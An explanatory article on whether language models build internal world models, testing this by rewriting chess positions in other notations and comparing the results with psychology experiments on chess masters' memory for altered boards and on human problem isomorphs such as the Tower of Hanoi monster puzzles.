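# Testing whether language models hold world models by changing how a problem is written

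## What a world model is and what it means to change the encoding

Language models are neural networks that continue text. Researchers disagree about how they process text that describes a situation, such as a game of chess or a route through a city. The network may build an internal representation of the situation, called a world model, and derive its answer from that, or it may rely only on regularities in the text. One way to test this is to take a problem that a model solves, rewrite it in another notation, and see whether the model still solves it.

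When a language model fails a problem that has been written in a different way, the failure might show that the model never represented the situation, or only that its training covered few ways of writing it down. Some critics have concluded from errors in chess that language models have no world model. But chess masters also remember positions less well when the board looks wrong, though they know the game. Loose terms make the two explanations hard to tell apart, so this section defines the terms first.

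### Everything arrives as a string

A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary (words, parts of words, single characters). A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the input text into tokens and replaces each one with a number. The network then computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) define a generative model as a function from sequences of tokens to probabilities for the next token.

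To ask a text-only model about a chess position, one has to write the position as a string, and there are many ways to do that. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested six language models as judges of chess positions. They point out that the strings for two equivalent positions generally differ in their tokens and token order, and that nothing in the network's architecture links them, so any link has to come from training.

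### Three things that go by the name of world model

Here, a world model is an internal representation from which one can recover the state of the situation described, and which the system uses to produce its answers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) makes this definition precise.

They start from a world W, which could be the set of all chess positions, and an observation function α, which turns a state w of that world into the network's input. They then cut the network in two at some layer. The part before the cut, f₁, turns the input into internal activity, and the part after it, f₂, turns the activity into output. The network contains a world model if some simple function g, usually a linear one, maps the internal activity onto a simplified description φ(w) of the state:

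g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

For chess, φ(w) might be the contents of the 64 squares. In practice the equation will hold only approximately. Researchers usually look for g by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict a property, such as the content of one square, from the network's activity.

Besides a successful probe, Li and colleagues require the world model to be *learned*, meaning that no equally simple function recovers the state from the raw input. Whether this condition holds can depend on the notation. If the input is an eight-by-eight grid with one symbol per square, each square has a fixed place in the input, so a linear function can pick out its content before the network has computed anything. If the input is a list of moves, finding where the pieces stand requires playing the moves through. A successful probe is therefore much stronger evidence of a world model when the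 input is a list of moves than when it is a grid. Li and colleagues also require the world model to be *emergent*, meaning that the output does not hold the state in an equally simple form, as it would if the training task were to print the board.

The last requirement is that the representation be *causal*, meaning that the output depends on it. Researchers test this by altering the representation and checking whether the output changes to match. Li and colleagues give the example of a 2017 network that predicted the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable, and fixing that neuron at one value or the other made the network write favourable or unfavourable text. Altering the internal representation of the board in a network trained on the game Othello has similarly changed its moves.

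In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 small networks on lists of chess moves. The ones with the most training data made legal moves more than 99.7% of the time on ordinary test games. The networks were then tested against adversaries, programs that play only legal moves but choose them to draw an illegal reply. Against most of the networks, at least one adversary succeeded nearly every time. One adversary chose its moves to make the board probe err. When it drew an illegal move from a network trained on 16 million human games, that move was also illegal on the board the probe recovered in at least four cases out of five. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks the recovered board has no causal role. But their probe read only the last layer, so they could have missed a board that earlier layers use.

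Other researchers use the term for something they can judge from a model's behaviour. For Vafa and colleagues, a model has recovered the world if the sequences it can generate are exactly the valid ones. This standard is demanding, but coming close to it can mean very little. They imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 disks high, in which play continues until the grid is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a valid move in more than 99% of states because columns are so rarely full. Li and colleagues worry that even perfect behaviour proves little, because a lookup table could predict every board in tic-tac-toe, and it would be odd to say that the table has a model of the game.

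In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, a world model is usually a forward simulator that predicts what happens next from a state and an action, so that a planner can try out actions before taking them. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes one built from a language model. The model receives the history of an interaction and the latest action, such as a command typed into a terminal, and generates the text that the environment would return. Its designers call the whole network the world model. That doesn't settle whether the network contains a world model in the representational sense, and a network could represent the current board without being able to simulate the next one.

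### One small position, written several ways

An encoding is the way a situation is written or displayed: its notation, symbols, names and layout. The standard encoding for a chess position is Forsyth-Edwards Notation, or FEN, a one-line text code. Take an endgame with a White king on g1, a White rook on d1, a Black king on g8 and a Black rook on a8, White to move. (Letters name the columns, or files, from a to h, and numbers the rows, or ranks, from 1 on White's side to 8 on Black's.) In FEN it is

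`r5k1/8/8/8/8/8/8/3R2K1 w - - 0 1`

The part before the first space gives the board rank by rank, from the eighth to the first, separated by slashes. Capital letters stand for White pieces, small letters for Black ones, and digits for runs of empty squares. So `r5k1` means a Black rook on a8, five empty squares, a Black king on g8 and one more empty square. The `w` means White is to move. The first dash means neither side may castle, and the second means no en passant capture is possible. The final two numbers count the half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the full moves of the game. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark for tracking chess positions, turns the same information into 75 labels, 64 for the squares and 11 for the rest. FEN leaves out earlier positions, which players need when claiming a draw by repetition.

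Chess moves can be written in different notations too. If the White rook moves from d1 to d7, the Universal Chess Interface (UCI) format gives the starting square followed by the destination, `d1d7`. Standard Algebraic Notation, used in chess books, is shorter, `Rd7`, but needs extra symbols when two rooks could reach the same square. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, chose UCI for training a chess model because algebraic notation can cause avoidable errors, even though it may be more common in the text that models learn from.

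The tokenizer re-encodes the text before the model processes it, a step that a human reader never sees. Dionisopoulos and colleagues found that the tokenizer of the Qwen2.5 models merges some neighbouring letters in a FEN string, so that three pawns in a row, `PPP`, can become one token. According to *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025), the tokenizer of Meta's Llama models does the same with `pk`, a Black pawn next to a Black king. So the number of tokens in a rank has no fixed relation to the number of squares.

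**Re-encoding** means writing the same situation in different symbols or a different layout, with no information lost. The endgame above could become a sentence: White has a king on g1 and a rook on d1, Black has a king on g8 and a rook on a8, it is White's turn, nobody may castle, and so on through the remaining fields. Or it could become a grid of plain characters, with the other fields listed underneath:

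```
8 | r . . . . . k .
7 | . . . . . . . .
6 | . . . . . . . .
5 | . . . . . . . .
4 | . . . . . . . .
3 | . . . . . . . .
2 | . . . . . . . .
1 | . . . R . . K .
    a b c d e f g h
```

The choice of encoding can greatly affect accuracy. In *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, for the board that results from a given move. It reached 47.4% accuracy with grids and 3.9% with FEN. Some of that gap may come from writing the answer rather than reading the question, since the models they tested also kept to the required output format less often with FEN. The grid is not always better. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini did somewhat better with FEN than with a grid of plain characters, while the format hardly affected xAI's Grok 3 Mini.

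A **symmetry transformation** keeps the notation and turns one situation into a different one that provably has the same value or solution. Rotate the example board by 180 degrees and the White king lands on b8, the White rook on e8, the Black king on b1 and the Black rook on h1:

`1K2R3/8/8/8/8/8/8/1k5r w - - 0 1`

Every legal move in one position has a counterpart in the other, so the two positions have the same evaluation. This holds only because they have no pawns, which move in one direction, and no castling rights. Hu and colleagues also use a left-right mirror, which works with pawns but not with castling rights, and a colour swap, in which the two sides trade places and the evaluation changes sign.

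A rotated board is a new position, with its pieces on other squares, though people often treat it as the old position written differently. A system could represent both boards correctly and still judge them differently. Stockfish, a leading chess engine, stores every square exactly, yet Hu and colleagues note that at a shallow search depth it can give equivalent positions different scores. Rotation also makes the string unusual. FEN normally starts with Black's home ranks and ends with White's, but in the rotated string the White king comes first.

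**Content change** means presenting a new and unusual situation in the usual notation. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, put the two kings and up to ten random pieces per side on random squares, threw out the impossible results, and wrote the rest in ordinary FEN. With only our four pieces, that might give

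`8/8/2K5/8/1r6/7R/5k2/8 w - - 0 1`

which still looks like an endgame. With twenty pieces it looks like nothing that play produces. The value of the first position is no guide to the value of this one, so a content change tests whether a model can apply the rules where it has few precedents. It does not test whether the model recognises an old situation under a new description.

In Li and colleagues' notation, re-encoding keeps the state w and replaces the observation function α with another, α′. The other two operations keep α and change w. All three can reduce training coverage, which is how much the system was trained on a given kind of situation in a given encoding.

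### What a failure could mean

Suppose a model plays sensibly from FEN but plays badly when the same positions are written in an unfamiliar form. According to the **missing-model explanation**, it fails because it never represented the underlying situation and only matched patterns of characters, which the new form lacks. If so, it should also fail in FEN when a position is strange enough that those patterns no longer help. No intervention should reveal an internal board that drives its moves, and practice in the new encoding should help mainly with positions that resemble the practice examples.

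The **narrow-coverage explanation** is that the model has a representation of the board but never learned to connect the new encoding to it. The equation above then holds for α but not for α′. If so, the model should handle strange positions as long as they are written in FEN. In the new encoding, it should fail even a simple comprehension check, such as naming the piece on d1. Teaching it the notation, without any chess advice, should restore most of the lost performance.

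Both explanations can be true of the same model. Li and colleagues suspect that anyone studying a general-purpose system will find at most a *local* world model, which holds for some situations and not others. A model might represent ordinary middlegames well but have no usable representation of a board with twenty pieces scattered at random.

A third possibility is that the model can translate the new encoding into a familiar one, but doing so takes extra time, working memory or computation. Kim and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, given a position in FEN, often drew the board as a grid and then reasoned from its drawing. The drawing uses up tokens, and a single copying error puts a piece on the wrong square for all the reasoning that follows. If **translation overhead** is the problem, the model should pass comprehension checks but still do worse on the main task. The gap should shrink when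 the model has more room to write and grow when the translation is longer.

The same study shows how hard it can be to tell these accounts apart. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 100,000 examples of best moves, with every board drawn as a grid. Before this training, the model found almost no best moves in either encoding. Afterwards, it found 18.1% on new grids and 16.8% in FEN, which this training had not included. So most of the gain carried over to FEN. The model could be turning both encodings into the same internal board. But it reasoned in writing before it answered, so it could also have redrawn the FEN positions as grids. Making it answer at once would prevent the redrawing, but then a model that needs to write out the translation would fail in the same way as one that cannot translate.

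## Chess masters' memory for scrambled, mirrored and shifted boards

Chess masters know the rules and can follow a game without seeing the board, so nobody doubts that they have a model of the game. If masters do worse when a position looks odd, a drop in performance does not by itself show that such a model is missing. Psychologists have measured drops of this kind since at least the early 1970s, almost always with a memory test. In most experiments they moved pieces to other squares, which makes a new position, and in only a few they drew the same position in a different way.

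### Five seconds to look at a board

The test comes from the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who published it in 1946. He showed players a position from a master game they did not know, removed it after 2 to 15 seconds, and asked them to rebuild it on another board. According to *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998), de Groot's grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly on average, while his weakest player, still a good club player, barely reached 50%. De Groot had also studied how players choose a move, and found no difference between strong and weaker players in how far ahead they looked or how many moves they considered.

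In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a "class A" player (rated two bands below a master) and a beginner. The players saw middle-game positions from real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, for five seconds each. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the class A player about eight and the beginner about four. In endgame positions, with 12 to 15 pieces, they placed about eight, seven and four correctly.

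Chase and Simon then took real positions and put the pieces back on random squares. The master's advantage vanished, and all three players now did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. So the master's advantage depended on how the pieces were arranged, not simply on having a better memory than other people.

The master's score also depended on which real positions he saw. De Groot's masters had replaced 23 or 24 pieces out of 25, while this master managed 16. Chase and Simon attributed the difference to their choice of positions, some of which came from games between weaker players and some from the middle of an exchange of pieces. The master complained that certain positions looked "unreasonable". When they tried nine positions from a book of puzzles taken from master games, still on an ordinary board, his score rose from 62% to 81%, and the other two players improved by about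 15 points each.

### Chunks and templates

Short-term memory holds only a handful of items, even in chess masters. If a master can hold about five items and still recall 20 or more pieces, each item must stand for four or five pieces. Chase and Simon called these items chunks. A chunk is a familiar group of pieces that the player has stored in long-term memory and recognises as one unit. A typical example is a castled king on g1 with pawns on f2, g2 and h2 and a knight on f3.

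Chase and Simon timed how quickly players placed pieces to find where one chunk ended and the next began. In a second task, the players copied a position they could look at as often as they liked. They usually placed successive pieces from a single glance within two seconds of each other, and paused longer when they glanced again. Chase and Simon therefore treated any pause of more than two seconds in the memory test as a boundary between chunks. Pieces within a chunk were much more likely than others to attack or defend each other, stand on neighbouring squares, or share a colour.

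According to their chunking theory, a player who looks at a board recognises some chunks and keeps a label for each in short-term memory. To rebuild the position, the player uses the labels to fetch the pieces from long-term memory. Storing a new chunk takes about eight seconds, so a player who sees the board for five seconds can only recognise old ones. Simon and a colleague estimated that a master knows some 50,000 chunks, roughly the number of words an educated person knows. The theory also explains how masters find good moves so quickly, since a chunk can bring to mind a move that often works with that pattern.

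The original theory could not easily explain how players remember positions after an interruption. If a player holds the chunks only in short-term memory, another task should erase them. But the psychologist Neil Charness found that players' scores fell by only 6 to 8% after a 30-second delay, even when he filled it with another task. Masters can also look at four or five boards in a row and recall a good part of each. To explain these results, Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon proposed that the chunks a player meets most often grow into templates. A template has a fixed core of about a dozen pieces and open slots that take the player well under a second to fill.

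Gobet and his colleagues built these ideas into a computer program called CHREST. It moves a simulated eye over thousands of positions from master games and stores the groups of pieces, or chunks, near each point where the eye lands. In a recall test, it searches the new board for chunks it has stored. Each chunk includes the exact squares of its pieces, so a king on g1 and a king on b1 belong to different chunks.

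According to the Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power*, David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang argue that familiar patterns alone do not account for chess experts' memory advantage. The experiments with altered boards bear on the narrower question of how closely a position must resemble those a player has already seen for stored patterns to help.

### Random boards

Putting the pieces on random squares changes the content of the board. Chase and Simon tested only three people, with two random middle-game boards each, yet many textbooks report that experts lose their whole advantage on such boards.

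In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) collected 13 experiments that showed players random boards for three to ten seconds. In 12 of them, the strongest group of players recalled more pieces than the weakest. The exception was Chase and Simon's own experiment, in which the beginner placed three pieces and the master two. Few of the experiments had enough players to give a significant result on their own, but 12 out of 13 would be very unlikely by chance. The advantage is small, however. A difference of 400 points in Elo rating, the numerical rating of chess skill, separates a good club player from a strong master. Players rated 400 points higher recall about one extra piece on random boards and about five on positions from real games.

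Gobet and Simon argue that stronger players recall the extra piece because random placement sometimes produces a familiar group of pieces, and players who know more groups recognize more of them. Versions of CHREST with more stored chunks also recall slightly more from random boards.

Strong players might also do better on random boards because they know which pieces to expect. Researchers usually make these boards by shuffling the pieces of a real position, so each side still has one king and a plausible number of pawns. To rule this explanation out, Gobet and Waters, in *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, also chose the pieces at random, so that a board might hold three Black knights or several kings. Among the 36 players they tested, grandmasters recalled 14.8% of the pieces on these boards, masters and experts 16.3%, ordinary club players 13.7% and weak club players 12.0%. After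 adjusting for age and general visual memory, they found that a grandmaster recalled about one and a quarter more pieces than an average club player. Stronger players did no better on a separate test of memory for shapes, and they did not place more pieces wrongly, as they would have if they had been guessing more.

The same grandmasters recalled 83.7% of the pieces in positions from real games. When the pieces were placed at random, their score fell by more than four fifths, even though they knew how every piece moves.

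### Familiar patterns on unfamiliar squares

Random placement destroys nearly everything that a player might recognise. The psychologist Pertti Saariluoma tried milder changes, which Gobet and Simon (1996) describe in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*. He divided a real position into four quarters and swapped two of them, such as the upper left and the lower right. The pieces in the swapped quarters kept their arrangement but stood in a different part of the board. After seeing the board for five seconds, players remembered the unmoved quarters fairly well but the swapped quarters less well than random boards. When Saariluoma moved all four quarters, recall fell close to the level for random boards.

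The players might have ignored the exchanged quarters, which are easy to notice because White's pieces appear on Black's side of the board. To address this objection, Saariluoma made a second kind of board by combining quarters from four different games, leaving each quarter in its original place. These boards made no sense as single games, and some were illegal, but players recalled them about as well as real positions.

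Both kinds of board count as content changes, because the new position generally has a different value from the old one. Together they show that recall in this test depends on whether small groups of pieces stand on the squares where players are used to seeing them, and hardly at all on whether the whole board could arise in a game. This weakens the case for treating good recall as a sign of understanding, since the players did well on boards that made no sense.

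The psychologist Dennis Holding thought instead that a chunk records how pieces relate to each other, for example that a bishop attacks a knight defended by a pawn, but not where on the board this happens. The same chunk could then serve for White and Black and for any part of the board, so a master would need about 2,500 chunks by Holding's estimate, instead of 50,000. In his theory, expertise depends more on general knowledge, search and evaluation than on a large store of patterns.

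Gobet and Simon object that moving a group of pieces changes what the pieces can do. With only a White pawn on d2 and a White bishop on e3, the bishop controls nine squares. If both pieces move three files to the right and four ranks up, the bishop is on h7 and controls one. A knight controls eight squares on c3 but only four on a3. A chunk without a location would therefore leave out much of what a player needs to know. That gives players a good reason to store locations, though it does not show that they do.

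Gobet and Simon tested the question with mirrored boards. They took quiet positions from little-known master games, with about 25 pieces each, and altered them in three ways:

- They turned the board upside down and exchanged the colours, so that White had Black's position and Black had White's.
- They exchanged left and right.
- They did both at once.

These are symmetry transformations, except in the few positions where a side may still castle. They preserve all the attacks and defences, so if chunks record only relations between pieces, recall should stay the same. Other researchers have given language models similar rotated and mirrored boards.

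Twenty-five players saw each board on a computer screen for five seconds. None of them reported noticing what kind of change Gobet and Simon had made. Exchanging the colours made no reliable difference, so Gobet and Simon combined those boards with the unaltered ones. Exchanging left and right did make a difference, whether or not they also exchanged the colours:

| Players | Normal and colour-reversed boards | Left and right exchanged | Loss in percentage points | Share of recall lost |
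|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters (5) | 77.3% | 62.9% | 14.4 | 19% |
| Experts (11) | 49.7% | 38.6% | 11.1 | 22% |
| Class A players (9) | 34.5% | 27.5% | 7.0 | 20% |

Mirroring the boards lowered masters' recall by twice as many percentage points as class A players', but every group lost about a fifth of its original recall. All groups still remembered the mirrored boards much better than random ones.

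The direction of the change matters because kings usually stand on one side of the board. Gobet and Simon counted king positions in 10,500 games and found that after 20 moves more than 80% of kings were on the right-hand side, as White sees it. Exchanging the colours leaves them there, but exchanging left and right moves them to the other side, where only about 8% of kings stand in ordinary play. The pawns and pieces around the king move with it, so the player faces arrangements that are sound but rare. The loss in recall therefore depends on how often players have seen similar arrangements, described in the previous section as training coverage.

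Gobet and Simon had run the same test on a simplified version of CHREST before they tested people. The program recalled 65.4% of the pieces on normal boards, 63.2% with colours exchanged, 53.3% with left and right exchanged, and 52.5% with both. Exchanging left and right lowered its recall by an average of 11.4 percentage points, compared with 10.3 for the human players. The program stores only chunks with exact locations, and Gobet and Simon conclude from the similar losses that human players mostly do the same.

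The two averages agree less well than they seem to. The program's figure is an average over 14 versions with different numbers of chunks, and these versions were not matched individually to the 25 players. In the program, the loss stopped growing at about 2,500 chunks. In the players, it doubled between class A and master, though even class A players should have had more chunks than that if the theory is right. Under the theory, players should also find fewer and smaller chunks on mirrored boards. The averages differed in that direction, but the differences were too small to be reliable. The errors fit the theory better. When left and right were swapped, players left out more pieces but did not put many more on wrong squares, as would be expected if they had recognised less of the board.

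Mirroring changes direction as well as location. A bishop that attacked a knight from the left now attacks it from the right, so mirroring would also disrupt a chunk that recorded directions but not squares. Gobet and Simon admit that no transformation moves the pieces while keeping all the relations between them, including their directions. They also accept that masters have some general concepts, such as the fork, an attack on two pieces at once. Their results rule out the extreme version of Holding's view, in which location plays no part.

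### The same position drawn in another way

A mirrored board is a different position, so none of these experiments shows what happens when only the encoding changes. Waters and Gobet came closer to testing this in *Mental Imagery and Chunks*, where they drew every piece on the lower right-hand corner of its square instead of in the middle. A player who knows the rule can work out each piece's square, so no information is lost and the change counts as a re-encoding. It is a mild one, because the pieces look the same and only their place within the square is unusual.

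The 36 players were those Gobet and Waters had tested on random boards. Each saw five positions of each kind for five seconds, both in the ordinary layout and with the pieces on the corners of the squares, and then had to put the pieces back. Some boards came from real games. On others, a third or two thirds of the pieces were random. "Shuffled" boards had the usual pieces on random squares, and on fully random boards both the pieces and their squares were random. The table gives the percentage of pieces recalled in the ordinary layout, then with the pieces on the corners.

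| Players | Real games | One third random | Two thirds random | Shuffled | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (7) | 83.7 → 40.4 | 28.7 → 19.7 | 20.3 → 10.8 | 18.3 → 9.5 | 14.8 → 11.2 |
| Masters and experts (12) | 61.3 → 36.4 | 25.9 → 19.6 | 19.1 → 10.1 | 17.0 → 12.2 | 16.3 → 10.5 |
| Class A and B (10) | 55.1 → 32.6 | 22.2 → 17.8 | 16.2 → 10.4 | 14.1 → 12.3 | 13.7 → 10.5 |
| Class C and D (7) | 40.1 → 26.3 | 16.9 → 15.6 | 15.4 → 7.4 | 12.3 → 9.7 | 12.0 → 7.7 |

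In positions from real games, a half-square displacement lowered the grandmasters' recall by 43 points, or 52% of their score on ordinary boards. The weakest club players lost 14 points, or 34%. The grandmasters fell to about the level the weakest players had reached on ordinary boards. The size of the loss is therefore a poor measure of how little someone understands, because it would rank the grandmasters last.

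Waters and Gobet explain the loss by proposing that players can recognise a chunk only when its pieces stand in the middle of their squares, so they must first mentally move each piece back to the middle. Under CHREST's existing timing rules, an imagined move takes 100 milliseconds to begin, plus 50 for each square the piece crosses diagonally, so moving a piece half a square takes 125 milliseconds. The program moves pieces one at a time, and the image of a moved piece begins to fade while the program works on the next. Recognising a chunk of three visible pieces takes 40 milliseconds on an ordinary board and 445 on a corner board. Re-centring all 25 pieces once would take more than three of the five seconds.

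To test this account, Waters and Gobet chose four versions of CHREST whose recall of ordinary game positions resembled that of the four groups of players, then gave them the corner boards. On corner boards made from real games, the versions recalled 44.8, 37.9, 30.4 and 23.7% of the pieces, from strongest to weakest, close to the human figures of 40.4, 36.4, 32.6 and 26.3%. When the program could move a whole group of pieces at once, its recall was far higher than people's, at 68.9% for the strongest version. This supports the idea that people re-centre pieces one by one.

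The program was less accurate on the other boards. It predicted that stronger players would keep some advantage on all of them, but with pieces on the corners, skill made a reliable difference only for positions from real games. Corner boards may also just be hard to look at, since recall fell on every kind of board, including fully random ones, which have few chunks to find.

Waters and Gobet looked for more direct signs that players mentally move the pieces by comparing bishops with knights. Moving a piece from the corner of its square to the middle means moving it diagonally, which is how a bishop moves but not a knight. If players imagine this movement, bishops should be easier to shift. When positions from real games were shown with the pieces on the corners of their squares, players recalled 22.9% of the bishops and 8.3% of the knights. In the ordinary layout, they recalled both about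 equally well.

In a follow-up, they checked whether players recall bishops better than knights whenever a board is hard to take in. They went back to data from 20 players who had seen ordinary boards for only one second, and found no advantage for bishops. The advantage therefore seems to be specific to the corner layout rather than a result of visual difficulty in general. This is good evidence that players shift pieces in their minds, but it does not show that shifting accounts for the entire loss in recall.

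The clearest case of a new notation comes from an older, smaller experiment, described by Gobet, in which Chase and Simon replaced the board and pieces with a grid of letters. Their class A player initially recalled about half as many pieces from the letters as from a real board, but the difference disappeared after about an hour of practice. In a related experiment, class A players recalled positions equally well from real boards and from the printed diagrams used in chess books, which they had presumably seen many times. The beginner was very sensitive to such changes.

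An hour is too short to learn much about chess, so the practice must have taught the player to read the letters, as the narrow-coverage explanation predicts. People who practise reading inverted text improve similarly. The letter experiment is the closest human parallel to giving a language model an unfamiliar notation, but the result comes from a single player.

### From masters to language models

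The comparison with language models works only if masters have a model of the board, and the five-second test cannot establish that they do. The simplified CHREST's recall fell about as much as people's did on mirrored boards, though it stores only groups of pieces and the squares they stood on, with no rules for how pieces move. A system that had only stored many familiar patterns could therefore do as well as a master on this test and show the same drop on mirrored boards.

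Blindfold chess, in which players hear the moves and never see the position, provides better evidence. Gobet describes an experiment in which Saariluoma read out games at two seconds per move and then asked where every piece stood. After 15 moves, masters could answer almost perfectly. They could do the same when the moves were random but legal, so they were not just remembering how games usually go. In another experiment, an expert memorised a 40-move game and then heard the names of squares in random order. He named the piece on each square, or said it was empty, with more than 95% accuracy and in about two seconds. To do this from a list of moves, a player has to work out the position. Li and colleagues ask for this kind of evidence in a neural network.

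Even this model of the board depends on familiar patterns. When Saariluoma read out random moves that broke the rules, the masters recalled less than 20% of the position. Someone who pictured the board as a plain grid of 64 squares could have followed illegal moves as easily as legal ones. With random legal moves, accuracy fell to about 60% after 25 moves, while for real games it stayed near 90%. The masters' model of the board is therefore partly local, in that it works best for positions that resemble those they know.

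A drop in performance alone therefore does not show that a language model has no model of the board. Grandmasters lost half their recall when the pieces were shifted by half a square, yet it would be wrong to conclude that they have no model of the board. The human results do not show that a language model has one either. There is separate evidence that masters do, and such evidence would also be needed for a language model.

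The tasks given to chess players and language models also differ. Researchers usually ask language models to choose a move, judge who is winning or say whether a move is legal. None of the experiments with mirrored boards or corner boards asked players to do any of these. The five-second test measures how much a person can take in at a glance. Gobet and Simon note that many different patterns may call up the same general idea, such as an attack on the king, and that only other tasks could show how general a player's knowledge is. A master who recalls fewer pieces from a mirrored board may still judge the position correctly when given time to study it.

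The other large difference between the master and a language model is time. The master sees the board for only five seconds, and much of the loss on corner boards may come from having no time to re-centre the pieces. A language model keeps the text of the position in its input while it works on the answer. It may still lack the room to translate an unfamiliar notation, particularly if it has to answer at once. But if it has plenty of room to write and still cannot identify the piece on d1, a time limit like the master's does not explain the failure.

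## Human problems that are the same underneath but not equally hard

The five-second chess test measures memory. Psychologists have also studied whether the way a problem is written affects how well people solve it when they have minutes to think. They use problem isomorphs, which are problems whose states and legal moves correspond one to one but whose wording or display differs. Zhang and Norman (1994) give a familiar example in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*: 73 × 27 is easier than LXXIII × XXVII, though the numbers are the same.

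### Picking numbers that add up to 15

Two players take turns to pick a number from 1 to 9, and neither may pick a number that has already gone. The first to hold three numbers that add up to exactly 15 wins. This game, number scrabble, is noughts and crosses in disguise. To see why, write the numbers in a magic square, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15:

```
2 | 7 | 6
9 | 5 | 1
4 | 3 | 8
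```

There are exactly eight ways to make 15 from three different numbers between 1 and 9, and the square has exactly eight lines. Every winning set of numbers is therefore a line, and picking a number amounts to marking its square. Here is a short game in both forms:

| Player | Number scrabble | Noughts and crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Picks 5 | X in the centre |
| Ben | Picks 7 | O in the middle of the top row |
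| Anna | Picks 6 and now needs 4 | X in the top right corner, threatening a diagonal |
| Ben | Picks 4 to stop her | O in the bottom left corner |
| Anna | Picks 8 and now needs 1 or 2 | X in the bottom right corner, threatening a column and a diagonal |
| Ben | Picks 2 | O in the top left corner |
| Anna | Picks 1 and wins with 6 + 1 + 8 | X completes the right-hand column |

Anna wins because picking 8 creates two threats and Ben can stop only one. On the grid, most adults would see this at a glance. With the numbers alone, Anna has to add each candidate to 5 and to 6, work out which number would bring each total to 15, and check that it is still free. Five numbers are left, so she may need ten such sums to find the move. Ben's first pick, 7, was already a mistake. Many people know that the right answer to a cross in the centre is a nought in a corner. In number scrabble the corners are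 the even numbers, but nothing about 7 makes it look worse than 6 or 8.

Someone who has never seen the magic square can still play number scrabble well by doing the sums, because the rules of an isomorph are complete in themselves. A chess position in a new notation, by contrast, is useless to a reader who doesn't know what the symbols stand for. A person who plays an isomorph badly may have missed the link with the familiar game, or may find the new rules hard to apply.

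### Monsters and globes

The most studied isomorphs come from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and several discs of different sizes, usually at least three. The solver moves one disc at a time between pegs to reach a given arrangement. Only the top disc on a peg can move, and no disc may go on top of a smaller one.

In the 1970s John Hayes and Herbert Simon rewrote the puzzle as stories about three monsters of different sizes, each of which should end up with a globe of its own size. In "Monster Move" the monsters pass globes to one another. In "Monster Change" each monster keeps its globe but can change the globe's size. Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, give the rules, which match those of the original if large and small trade places:

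| Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|
| Disc | Globe | Monster |
| Peg | Monster | Size of globe |
| Only the smallest disc on a peg can move | A monster with two globes can pass on only the larger | If two globes are the same size, only the larger monster's can change |
| A disc cannot join a smaller disc | A globe cannot go to a monster holding a larger one | A globe cannot change to the size of a larger monster's globe |

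People find these versions far harder. Lewis and Spoor's *Thinking With a Mouse* (1993) reports that Hayes and Simon's solvers took less than two minutes on average for the discs and about half an hour for Monster Change. Monster Change took about twice as long as Monster Move. In 1985 Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon tried a wider range of versions. Kotovsky and Kushmerick report that the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, which was the original with discs. The number of choices and the length of the shortest solution were the same in every version, so neither can explain why some were so much harder, even for people who had the complete rules in front of them.

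Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon attributed the difference in difficulty to how much a solver must hold in mind to check whether a move is legal. Suppose the large monster has a medium globe, the other two both have small ones, and the solver wants to change the medium monster's globe to large. The solver has to notice that two globes are the same size, recall that only the larger monster's can change, imagine the medium monster with a large globe, and then check that no larger monster already has one. The move is legal. The equivalent move with discs is to take the top disc off a stack of two and put it on an empty peg, which a solver can see is legal without working through these checks.

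When the experimenters showed people single moves and asked whether each was legal, people took longer to answer if they had to picture more things. In Monster Move, people compared two globes faster when one monster held both than when two monsters held them.

These delays were too short to explain a sixteenfold difference by themselves. The order and timing of the moves suggested that difficulty with planning also contributed. At first people moved slowly, broke rules, and ended up as far from the goal as they had started. Then they solved the puzzle in the last minute or so, about equally fast in every version. In the last five moves, a long pause and a short one were followed by a long pause and two short ones, as if people were planning two moves at a time. According to Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon, the rules took up so much working memory that people could not plan even two moves ahead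 until practice made the rules easier to hold in mind.

Kotovsky and Kushmerick turned this account into a computer program whose working memory holds about five items. When the load reaches five, each item has a 50% chance of being lost. The rule about where a globe may go takes up four items in Monster Move and five in Monster Change, so in Monster Change the rule alone fills the memory before the program has formed an image of any globe. Each time the program breaks a rule, it is exposed to the rule again and may store it as one chunk, which then counts as one item.

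If a tester had stopped these people halfway, the record would have shown illegal moves and no progress, as one would expect from someone with no grasp of the puzzle. Lewis and Spoor think that in a sense they had none. People can easily imagine a disc moving between pegs because real objects move like that, but real objects don't change size according to rules of etiquette. Lewis and Spoor therefore think the main obstacle in Monster Change is the lack of a usable mental model rather than memory load. They point out that a physical version with inflatable balloons, which showed the current state and so should have reduced memory load, had done little to help untrained solvers. When they let people change the globes with a mouse click and see the result at once, solution times were about half the 42 minutes people needed with pencil and paper.

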